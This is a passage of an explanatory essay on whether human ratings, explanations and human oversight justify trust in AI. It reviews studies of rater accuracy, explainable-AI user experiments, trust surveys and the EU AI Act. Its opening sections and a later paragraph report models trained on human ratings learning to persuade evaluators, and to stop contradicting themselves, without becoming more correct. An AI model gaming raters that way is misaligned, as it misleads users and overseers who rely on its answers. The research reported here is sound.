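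Automatic checks can also fail, as the two easy tests did in the programming experiment. But when the check is thorough, a wrong answer gets no reward, however persuasive it is. Human ratings therefore now matter most for questions that no program can check, including much of the personal advice people ask chatbots for. Raters often find the answers to these questions hard to verify too.

### When ratings track correctness

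Ratings can help even if raters are sometimes wrong. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one that is better written. Some have the time and means to check, and choose the correct answer. The others go by appearance, and 70 per cent of them choose the wrong one.

Suppose every rater who checks the answers chooses the correct one, and 30 per cent of those who don't check also choose it. If 20 per cent of raters check, only 44 per cent of all raters choose the correct answer (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30), so the reward model will score the wrong answer higher and stronger training will make the model worse. If 40 per cent check, 58 per cent choose the correct answer, and the same training makes the model better. Training improves the model only if more than about 29 per cent of raters check.

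This helps explain why the evidence is mixed. Raters who had a short source text helped halve the rate at which GPT-3 made things up. Crowd workers without internet access became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. In the reading experiment, a reward model without access to the passage rewarded persuasion, while one with access contributed to a large gain in accuracy.

Human ratings track correctness when raters can verify an answer in the time they have. Adding more raters reduces random mistakes, but it won't help if the same fluent but wrong answer convinces most of them. More time, access to sources, or a tool that finds errors would let more raters check answers.

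Wen and colleagues point out that companies also use public ratings to evaluate and advertise their models, and that these ratings often come from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on a comparison. A developer who cites human ratings as evidence of reliability should say what the raters could look up, how long they had, and how often they noticed errors planted to test them.

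## Whether explanations help people judge AI outputs

People usually want an explanation to help them decide something, such as whether to accept a model's advice. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to give them to some people and not to others, then compare how well each group decides. Most proposals for explaining AI don't include such an experiment.

### How seldom researchers test explanations on people

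Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and found 18,254 papers whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". The team read those 253 papers, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested their method on people, or 0.7 per cent of the 18,254. A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives the number as 126.

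The real share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for "human" or "user" next to words such as "test", "trial" or "interview", but not "study", so it could miss an abstract that reports "a user study". Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers on explainable AI that did include user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. The 18,254 papers also include any that mention "transparent AI", some of which probably propose no method to test.

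Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 per cent. Other counts are somewhat higher but still low. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11 per cent of 617 machine learning papers, and an earlier survey cited by Suh and colleagues found them in about 20 per cent of 300 papers.

Many of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many recruited students to try tools meant for doctors or pilots. Participants often only had to say whether they found something explainable or preferred it to an obviously worse alternative. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reports that 170 of 206 peer-reviewed papers gave no reason for their sample size. Some researchers also have a conflict of interest. *How explainable AI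 affects human performance* (2024), a review of 52 publications with user studies of heat maps, found that about half included the study to evaluate the researchers' own technical innovation.

Pičulin and colleagues add that most user studies don't compare explanations with a baseline or with placebo explanations, which look informative but contain nothing useful. Without a placebo, researchers can't tell whether people responded to the content of an explanation or merely to getting one.

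### What explanations add to AI advice

The best summary of the stronger experiments is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which pools the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. It includes only experiments that had a control group, assigned different people to each condition, and measured how often participants made the correct choice.

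Haag expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.52 standard deviations would lift an average person above about 70 per cent of those without help, and a gain of 0.09 above about 54 per cent.

| Comparison | Gain in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
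| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| – studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The comparison with no support included 4,589 participants, and the comparison with AI advice alone included 7,706. Most of the benefit seems to come from the advice itself. A company that compares staff using its AI system with unaided staff could report a substantial improvement and credit it to the system's explanations, even though the advice alone would have helped nearly as much.

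Even the gain of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Reported gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, which Haag judged from problems such as unclear random assignment and the exclusion of participants after the experiment. In the 17 low-risk studies, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Haag's standard was fairly lenient, since he still counted a study as low-risk if its only fault was having no plan published in advance. When he left out the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

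Haag's average seems to be near zero because explanations added little in most experiments, not because large benefits in some settings offset large harms in others. When he removed five unusual results, most of the variation between experiments disappeared and the average hardly changed.

He also compared three kinds of explanation, again measuring the gain over AI advice alone:

| Kind of explanation | Gain in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
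|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Of the three kinds of explanation, only feature attributions produced a statistically significant gain. But the differences between the kinds could easily be due to chance, and the estimates for examples and counterfactuals are very imprecise, so this doesn't show that feature attributions work best. Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type.

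The meta-analysis covers only classification tasks, in which people choose between set options and each choice is right or wrong. Haag left out numerical estimates, such as the price of a house, and experiments that showed explanations only after a task, to help people learn. Most of the explanations were post-hoc, so the results provide little evidence about interpretable models. The meta-analysis also measures how often people decided correctly, rather than how well they recognised the AI's mistakes.

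### Better scores without better judgement

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. People then accept or reject each answer. Because there are only two options, someone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one.

With explanations, people accept 85 per cent of the AI's right answers, up from 70 per cent without them, and 60 per cent of its wrong answers, up from 40 per cent.

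| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 68 | 76 |

With explanations, people got eight more questions right, but they also accepted 12 of the AI's mistakes instead of 8. A researcher who measured only accuracy would miss the second change. The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers shrank from 30 percentage points to 25, so by this measure they became worse at telling good advice from bad. Other measures of the same ability would put people with and without explanations about level. Whichever measure is used, accuracy improved because explanations made people more willing to agree with an AI that was usually right, not because people spotted more of its mistakes.

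With explanations, people rejected 8 of the AI's wrong answers and 12 of its right ones. They would have done even better if they had accepted every answer and scored 80. To beat the AI, people must reject more wrong answers than right ones.

The benefit also depends on how good the AI is. If p is the share of questions it gets right, a the share of right answers people accept, and b the share of wrong answers they accept, then

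share of correct decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, by 15 percentage points when the AI was right and by 20 points when it was wrong. If p is the proportion of answers the AI gets right, explanations improve people's score only when 0.15p is greater than 0.20(1 − p), so the AI must be right more than about 57 per cent of the time. If it were right only half the time, explanations would lower people's score from 65 to 62.5.

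A good test of explanations has to include cases where the AI is wrong. Otherwise, anything that makes participants agree with the AI more also makes them more accurate. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice.

### Clinicians and the biased model

An experiment led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, tested what happens when the AI is systematically wrong. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary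 disease, a long-term lung condition.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Some predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by making it likely to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

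Without AI, participants were right about 73 per cent of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports the two gains with the unbiased model. When the model was biased, explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points clinicians had lost, a difference that could be due to chance.

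A heat map for a biased prediction could highlight a part of the X-ray that had little to do with the diagnosis. To recognise this as a warning, a clinician had to know what the colours meant, see that the model was relying on the wrong area, and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

The participants were answering a survey, not treating patients, and the only explanations they had were heat maps. A different explanation, or training in how to read this one, might have worked better. But the experiment is strong evidence against the assumption that professionals will notice a faulty model if someone shows them how it reached its answer.

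Other studies of doctors also found that explanations added little benefit. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. An AI's suggestions strongly influenced their prescriptions, but adding an explanation had no further effect. The doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations were also unrelated to whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions. Developers who ask doctors whether they like an explanation may therefore learn very little about how it affects the doctors' decisions.

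*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent on their own, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and 88.5 per cent with predictions and heat maps. The increase from adding heat maps was not statistically significant, and practice may have contributed to it, since each surgeon went through the conditions in that order.

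### Explanations written by language models

Being easier to read than a heat map doesn't make a chatbot's explanation easier to judge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with the models' explanations. Participants overestimated how often the answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

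A language model gives each possible answer a probability, and in a study by Steyvers and colleagues, these probabilities predicted whether an answer was right better than people's own impressions did. The models' normal explanations left this information out. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express uncertainty when the probability was low, people judged the accuracy of the answers better and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

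This result is encouraging, but people improved because they learned how confident the model was, not because they could follow its reasons. The remedy also depends on the model's confidence being reliable, since a model that is confidently wrong would still mislead people.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied what makes people accept a wrong answer. They first watched people use a language model and talk through their thinking, then ran an experiment with 308 participants. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the response included links to sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

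Developers can easily make use of the effect of sources by adding ones that readers can open. Contradictions are a less dependable safeguard. In the study by Wen and colleagues, a model trained to convince evaluators stopped contradicting itself, although its answers were hardly any more correct. If developers make explanations more coherent without also improving the answers, they may remove one of the few signs of error that readers notice.

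### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

Explanations are most likely to help when they make an answer much easier to check than to find. Suppose a model's answer is that 8,633 is not prime. Most people couldn't verify this quickly, but if the explanation includes 89 × 97 = 8,633, anyone with a calculator can confirm it in seconds. The check works even if the model didn't use this multiplication to reach its answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that an explanation may not need to be faithful when the user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

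A feature attribution rarely lets people check whether an AI's prediction is correct. If it shows that a missed payment lowered an applicant's score, a loan officer can look up that payment but can't check whether the applicant will repay the loan.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. How often they accepted its mistakes depended on how hard the maze was, how much effort the explanation took to use, and how much money they could earn. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so they will sensibly ignore an explanation that takes as long to check as the problem takes to solve.

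Explanations designed for a particular job can reduce that effort. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a project to help academic conference organisers match papers to reviewers. In a simplified version of the task, highlighting relevant text in the documents helped people choose. AIhub reports that general-purpose methods did worse in the same researchers' work with fraud analysts, where none of LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter (another attribution method) improved decisions.

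Some positive evidence also comes from professionals doing their normal work. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight specialists to mark brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings, a slow task on which experts often disagree. The specialists worked alone, with an AI that showed only its predictions, or with one that also explained them. In some sessions they had the AI's help from the start, and in others they marked the recording first and then used the AI to review their work. When they used it for review, their median performance at finding individual events was about 30 per cent better with the AI that explained its predictions than with the one that didn't.

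Eight people is a very small sample, though each scored about twelve hours of recordings. The transparent version also displayed the AI's confidence and the threshold it used, so the explanations may not be the only reason for its better results. It took longer to use, and most of the specialists preferred having help from the start, which was faster.

### Making people decide first

Another advantage of the sleep study's review sessions was that the specialists had already formed an opinion. When people see the AI's answer first, it can anchor their own judgement. Designers can prevent this through cognitive forcing, which means asking people for an initial answer before showing them the AI's advice, or adding some other step that makes them stop and think.

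Kraft and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people often followed an AI's wrong suggestions unless the design prompted them to think carefully. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced this error, so a company that chose designs by customer satisfaction would probably reject them.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, note that some researchers doubt whether deciding before seeing the AI's advice makes people think more critically. When people revise their answers after seeing the advice, their accuracy may rise simply because they move towards an AI that is usually right, and they may also move towards it when it is wrong. As in the worked example, researchers can resolve this ambiguity by counting separately how often people accept right and wrong advice.

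### Counterfactuals with a range

In Cau and Spano's own experiment, 288 people approved or rejected eight loan applications, some with no AI, some with predictions alone, and some with one of four kinds of explanation. They were not asked to decide before seeing the AI's help. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, though participants found them harder to understand. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also made people rely on it more and reduced their mental effort. Feature attributions did not improve accuracy over the other kinds of AI help.

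That result differs from Haag's average for counterfactuals, which was close to zero. The details of the counterfactual may matter. An ordinary one gives a single alternative, such as "the AI would value this house €50,000 lower if its living area were 100 square metres". An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 95 to 105 square metres, so people may learn more from it about how the model behaves.

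Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two with feature scores and with no explanation, using 236 people recruited online. The participants worked through three rounds:

- They saw a house's details, the AI's price and any explanation, then estimated the true price. Those with interval counterfactuals made smaller errors than those with no explanation.
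- They saw only the details, then estimated both the true price and the price the AI would give. The explanations they had seen earlier made no significant difference to either estimate.
- They chose whether to let the AI set the price or do it themselves, with a chance of winning a gift card that depended on their accuracy. Those with interval counterfactuals chose the AI more often, except when some of the house's details were hidden.

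In Röber and colleagues' study, only the group given interval counterfactuals did significantly better than the group without explanations. The differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant, so the results don't support the paper's description of interval counterfactuals as clearly superior to the others. The second round also suggests that people hadn't learned much about how the model worked.

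In the third round, relying on the AI was usually a good decision, because participants tended to make larger errors on their own. Röber and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, so it is unknown whether people with interval counterfactuals would have followed a bad model just as readily. They acknowledge that testing whether trust was warranted would require varying the accuracy. The study is still a useful addition to the meta-analysis because participants estimated a number rather than choosing between two options.

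### Who benefits

The people who benefit most from explanations don't always get to decide whether to use them. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experienced ones did not benefit significantly. Junior doctors have more to learn from being shown the right part of a scan, but they may also be less able to tell when an explanation points to the wrong part. Kraft and colleagues also cite work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations helped only when the AI performed better than people working alone. An organisation whose experts outperform its AI therefore has little reason to expect explanations to improve their decisions.

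Personality may also matter, though the findings conflict. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from designs that made them think. Cau and Spano looked for a similar difference in the loan task but found none in accuracy or mental effort.

People who build AI systems are more positive. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. The explanations had helped significantly according to 44.1 per cent, and moderately according to 32.4 per cent. But 44.1 per cent reported not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share reported difficulty explaining the results to end users. Only four people (11.8 per cent) had run a user study.

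These answers are compatible with the experiments. More than half of the respondents had used explanations to find patterns in data or to debug models, and neither task requires an explanation to be right every time. Still, 23.5 per cent either had not tested whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were, so some may have misjudged how much the explanations helped. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey.

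For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. They found that most of the organisations' explanations went to machine learning engineers debugging a model, rather than to the people its decisions affected. Engineers can test a doubtful explanation by retraining the model, whereas a loan officer usually can't find out until much later whether an explanation led to the right decision.

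## What public trust responds to, and what the law promises

The people affected by an AI system usually have even less chance to test it than the staff who use it. A loan applicant sees the decision and perhaps an explanation or a sentence on the bank's website about human oversight. The last step of the reassurance is that such information gives people good grounds for trust. That works only if their trust rises when a system is accurate and well supervised, and falls when it isn't. In experiments, trust often responds to other things, such as how the system presents its advice or whether people can adjust the result.

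### Explainability and trust in 90 studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They call this correlation moderate in their summary and weak in their analysis. "Weak" is correct on the scale they use, which classifies correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 as weak.

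If explainability and trust both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.2 means that about 56 of every 100 people who score above average for explainability also score above average for trust, compared with 44 of every 100 who score below average for explainability. The 0.2 is an average, and results vary widely between studies. Given the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to nearly 0.4.

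Their conclusion that explainability "does indeed bolster trust" goes further than a correlation can support, because people who already trust a system may find its explanations clearer. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the result is mostly about what people say. It also doesn't show whether the systems deserved people's trust.

Atf and Lewis borrow Dwyer's distinction between "trust enforcement", which means selecting information to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment", which means giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide. An explanation that exposes a bad model should lower trust, so a high trust rating can't be the test of a good explanation.

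### Stated trust and delegated decisions

A questionnaire can't show whether people would let an AI decide when a mistake has consequences for them. To test this, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, had 360 people sort mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Almost nine in ten reported knowing little or nothing about mushrooms.

The participants first practised on five mushrooms. For each one, they saw the model's estimated probability and SHAP scores for the mushroom's features, and then learned the right answer. They then saw 20 new mushrooms without any prediction. For each, they could answer themselves or delegate the decision to the model, which was right about 16 of the 20. They earned 15 points for a correct answer and lost either 25 or 10 points for a wrong one, depending on their group.

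People delegated only 35 per cent of the decisions. When they decided for themselves they were wrong about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for the model. At those error rates, the expected scores for all 20 mushrooms are:

| Penalty for a mistake | Delegating every decision | Making every decision alone |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 140 | −58 |
| 10 points | 200 | 76 |

Some caution was reasonable, since five examples provide little evidence about a model. But people did not delegate significantly more or less often when the penalty was larger, or when the practice round let them alter a mushroom's features and watch the model's probability and SHAP scores change.

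After the test, most participants said they tended to trust the model, although they had mostly declined to use it. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues think the model's low error rate impressed the participants. That would be a sensible reason for trust, but all the participants had the same model, so the experiment can't show whether a worse one would have received lower trust ratings.

### More trust in the same recommendations

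Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, also found that participants' ratings did not match their behaviour. They gave 34 people with programming experience nine proposed changes to real Python programs. For each change, the participants saw GPT-4o's recommendation to accept or reject it, with varying amounts of explanation, and then made their own decision.

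| What participants saw | Trust rating (out of 5) | Decisions that agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Recommendation, reasons and detailed explanations attached to the code | 3.99 | 77% |

People rated the fully explained version highest but followed it less often than the version with reasons alone. The sample was small. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only statistically significant difference in trust was between full explanations and none, and the only one in agreement was between reasons alone and none.

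In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the AI's recommendations always matched what the project had decided, so better advice doesn't account for the higher rating for full explanations. The explanations also didn't prove how the model had reached its advice, because the researchers had prompted it to elaborate on feedback it had already written. The experiment included no wrong recommendations, so it can't show whether fluent explanations of bad advice would have raised trust just as much.

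They suggest that detailed explanations give people more to object to. One participant noticed that the AI's argument seemed to contradict its recommendation to reject a change, and accepted the change. Noticing such a contradiction is good practice, but the project had rejected the change, as the AI recommended. A fault in the experiment's software paired some sets of changes with some versions more often than others, so differences between the changes may explain part of the result.

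### Who built the system and who can change it

The reassurance appeals to human involvement as well as explanation, and some evidence suggests that people care who made a system. In *eRollin' On Green*, Cech and Wagner (2019) studied a tool in Vienna, created with help from the local community, that showed people their carbon footprint from travel. According to Atf and Lewis, users appreciated detailed explanations of the data and calculations, but these did not notably change their experience or their intention to use the tool. Users trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had built it, rather than a company seeking profit.

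It is reasonable to consider this, because a developer with nothing to sell has less motive to mislead, and honesty is one of the qualities O'Neill wants people to look for. But a well-meaning researcher can still miscalculate the emissions of a bus. The case also comes from one neighbourhood and one tool whose errors would do little harm.

Control over the result can matter more than confidence in the developer. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid people according to how well they forecast students' test scores. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. They were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast more accurately as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so people apparently wanted some control rather than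 a lot of it.

In this experiment, a small amount of human involvement led people to rely on a better forecaster. But a slider that moves a forecast by a few points would probably be just as reassuring on a bad algorithm, so the same finding could help someone sell one. The experiment also didn't vary the experts' role, so it doesn't show how much the words "built by experts" contributed.

Honeycutt and colleagues found the opposite effect in an experiment with 153 people, reported in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020). People who gave feedback to an image-recognition system trusted it less and thought it less accurate than those who did not, whether or not the system improved in response.

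The two experiments are compatible if control and correction affect people differently. Dietvorst's participants could change the forecast that determined their pay. People who correct a system have to look for its mistakes, and they may remember those mistakes better than its successes. In later experiments, giving feedback lowered trust when there was an objectively right answer but not when people gave their opinions, which suggests that the kind of task matters too. That fits WeBuildAI, where participants expressed their priorities for sharing out food and came to see the procedure as fairer.

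Most people never take part in AI development and only hear that others did. In *Do Citizens Trust Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence?*, Kleizen, Van Dooren and colleagues (2023) tested such messages in two survey experiments that told citizens about ethical safeguards in government AI projects. The six safeguards included a human in the loop, legal compliance and technical robustness. The information had little or no effect on trust or on support for the projects. People's existing trust in government, trust in AI and worries about privacy predicted both much better.

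This is the most direct evidence on how the reassurance works as a public message, and it suggests that it doesn't work very well. A short text in a survey is a weak treatment, though, and years of visible, competent oversight might have more effect. The result is also mildly encouraging, because it means an organisation can't easily gain trust by announcing that humans are involved. But if people ignore all such announcements, they will also ignore those that describe real safeguards.

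### What people want, and how they think chatbots work

People generally like AI that somebody can understand, according to seven studies with 2,475 participants reported in *Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022). Participants valued this interpretability whether the AI made the decision or only gave advice, and considered it more important when the stakes were high or when a resource, such as a vaccine, was scarce. But in those same situations, they prioritized accuracy when they had to choose between an interpretable system and a more accurate one.

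London makes much the same choice for medicine. That preference is sensible if the trade-off is real, though Rudin would object that many decisions based on a few meaningful facts don't require a choice between accuracy and explainability. A poll that asks people to choose between the two may therefore pose a choice that a bank or court doesn't face.

Surveys show that people want someone in charge of AI, even when they use it carelessly themselves. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Fewer than half (46 per cent) were willing to trust AI systems, and 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation. But about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they relied on its output without checking its accuracy. These employees depended on AI more than the general level of trust would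 suggest, whereas people in the mushroom experiment claimed more trust than they showed. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 55 per cent of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

Many people also misunderstand what a chatbot does. In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, asked American adults what happens when they ask a system like ChatGPT a question. About 45 per cent thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21 per cent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28 per cent chose the correct description, that it predicts words from patterns it has learned.

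These misconceptions make human involvement sound more reassuring than it is. If a chatbot followed a script that people had written and checked, users would have excellent reason to trust its answers, because someone would have read each one beforehand. With a learned model, people may have checked thousands of other answers, but a user's question can produce text that nobody has seen before. A company can therefore mislead most of its audience even when what it says about human involvement is true.

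### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for information and oversight in "high-risk" systems, and human participation in development doesn't substitute for either. High-risk systems include AI for assessing people's creditworthiness or sorting job applications. These rules generally don't cover asking a chatbot for a recipe or an opinion.

| Provision | Who benefits directly | What it requires | What it leaves open |
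|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Enough transparency to interpret outputs and use them properly, with instructions covering accuracy, limits and risks | How far anyone must be able to explain a single output |
| Article 14 | The people assigned to oversee the system | A design that lets them understand its limits, interpret its outputs, override them and stop the system | How many errors they must catch, and how many outputs they must review |
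| Article 86 | A person affected by a decision | A clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | How detailed the explanation must be, and what counts as a main element |

Article 13 doesn't oblige a developer to use an interpretable model. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its outputs, but only "where applicable". A supplier could provide thorough test results and still be unable to tell the bank why the model refused a particular applicant. The applicant has no right under this article to see the instructions.

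Article 14 concerns people who oversee a system during its use, so a developer can't satisfy it by pointing to the humans who labelled the data. It requires a design that helps overseers stay aware that they might follow the system too readily. This awareness may not be enough, since the biased model in the Michigan experiment misled clinicians even when they saw explanations. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily traits, the Act also generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

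Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives the applicant a right to an explanation. It covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit assessment, but only when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She has to ask the bank, rather than the company that developed the model, to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation of the AI's role could be as simple as "the model's score led to the refusal". The explanation of the main elements should add something about her own case, though a bank and an applicant could easily disagree about how much.

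Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for listed uses such as lending in August 2026, but the EU postponed the high-risk duties shortly before that. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Article 86 is less clear. It belongs to a different chapter of the Act, whose general starting date was 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and an applicant may struggle to use it before the other rules for those systems apply.

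### The ruling on credit scores

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people in the EU some rights to an explanation by entitling them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted these words on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated the customer's credit as too poor. The credit company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, resisted disclosing how the assessment worked.

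The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

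That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the rejected loan applicant that the bank would have approved her without the missed payment. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a merely plausible account, such as the one Haiku gave of its addition. An approximation like LIME's is harder to judge. The Court didn't decide how faithful a post-hoc explanation has to be, or what a company should do if its model is too complicated for anyone to state the principles it applied.

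Trade secrets don't automatically override the right. A company that claims one must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Under this approach, the owner of a tool like COMPAS could not avoid that review simply by calling its formula confidential.

The GDPR guarantees this information for decisions made solely by automated means, so an applicant may be entitled to less of an explanation if a loan officer really considers her case. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court narrowed this gap by holding that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the duty by having an officer approve whatever the score indicates. Article 86 should narrow the gap further, because it covers decisions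 that people make on the basis of an AI's output.

These rules don't guarantee that a decision is right, but an applicant who knows the reasons for it can challenge them, and a general promise of human oversight doesn't give her those reasons.

### What an accurate statement would have to specify

An organisation that wants to cite human involvement as a reason for trust would have to replace the phrase with details that somebody could check:

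- **The system and its use.** The statement should name the version of the model and the group of people it covers.
- **The human decisions.** It should also identify what people chose and what they left to training. If users or affected people took part, it should name something they changed.
- **The test results.** Readers need to know how often the system was wrong, on which cases, and who did the testing.
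- **The available explanation.** The organisation should say whether it can give reasons for a single output and, if these come from a post-hoc method, how it checked them.
- **The review of outputs.** A reviewer who reads the whole file differs from one who sees a score for ten seconds. The share of decisions that reviewers reverse is informative, and so is the share of planted errors they catch.
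- **The remedy.** An affected person needs the name of an office that can correct the record or change the decision.

For the bank with the four-number model, a statement along these lines might read as follows, with invented figures:

> Our staff chose 50,000 past loans, three facts about each applicant and a cut-off of 80 per cent. A computer procedure set the weight of each fact. We then tested the model on 4,000 later loans. Six per cent of the borrowers it would have approved failed to repay. We don't know how many of the people we turned away would have repaid. A loan officer reads the file before every refusal, and last year our officers reversed 40 of every 1,000 refusals the model recommended. If we refuse you, we will tell you which facts counted against you and what would have changed the result. Our appeals office can correct your record and reverse the decision.

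The experiments of Kleizen and colleagues suggest that this statement might not make the bank more popular. Some applicants would trust the model less after reading that nobody knows how many good borrowers it rejects. But a regulator or a journalist could check whether the statement was true by asking for the 4,000 test loans and the record of reversals.
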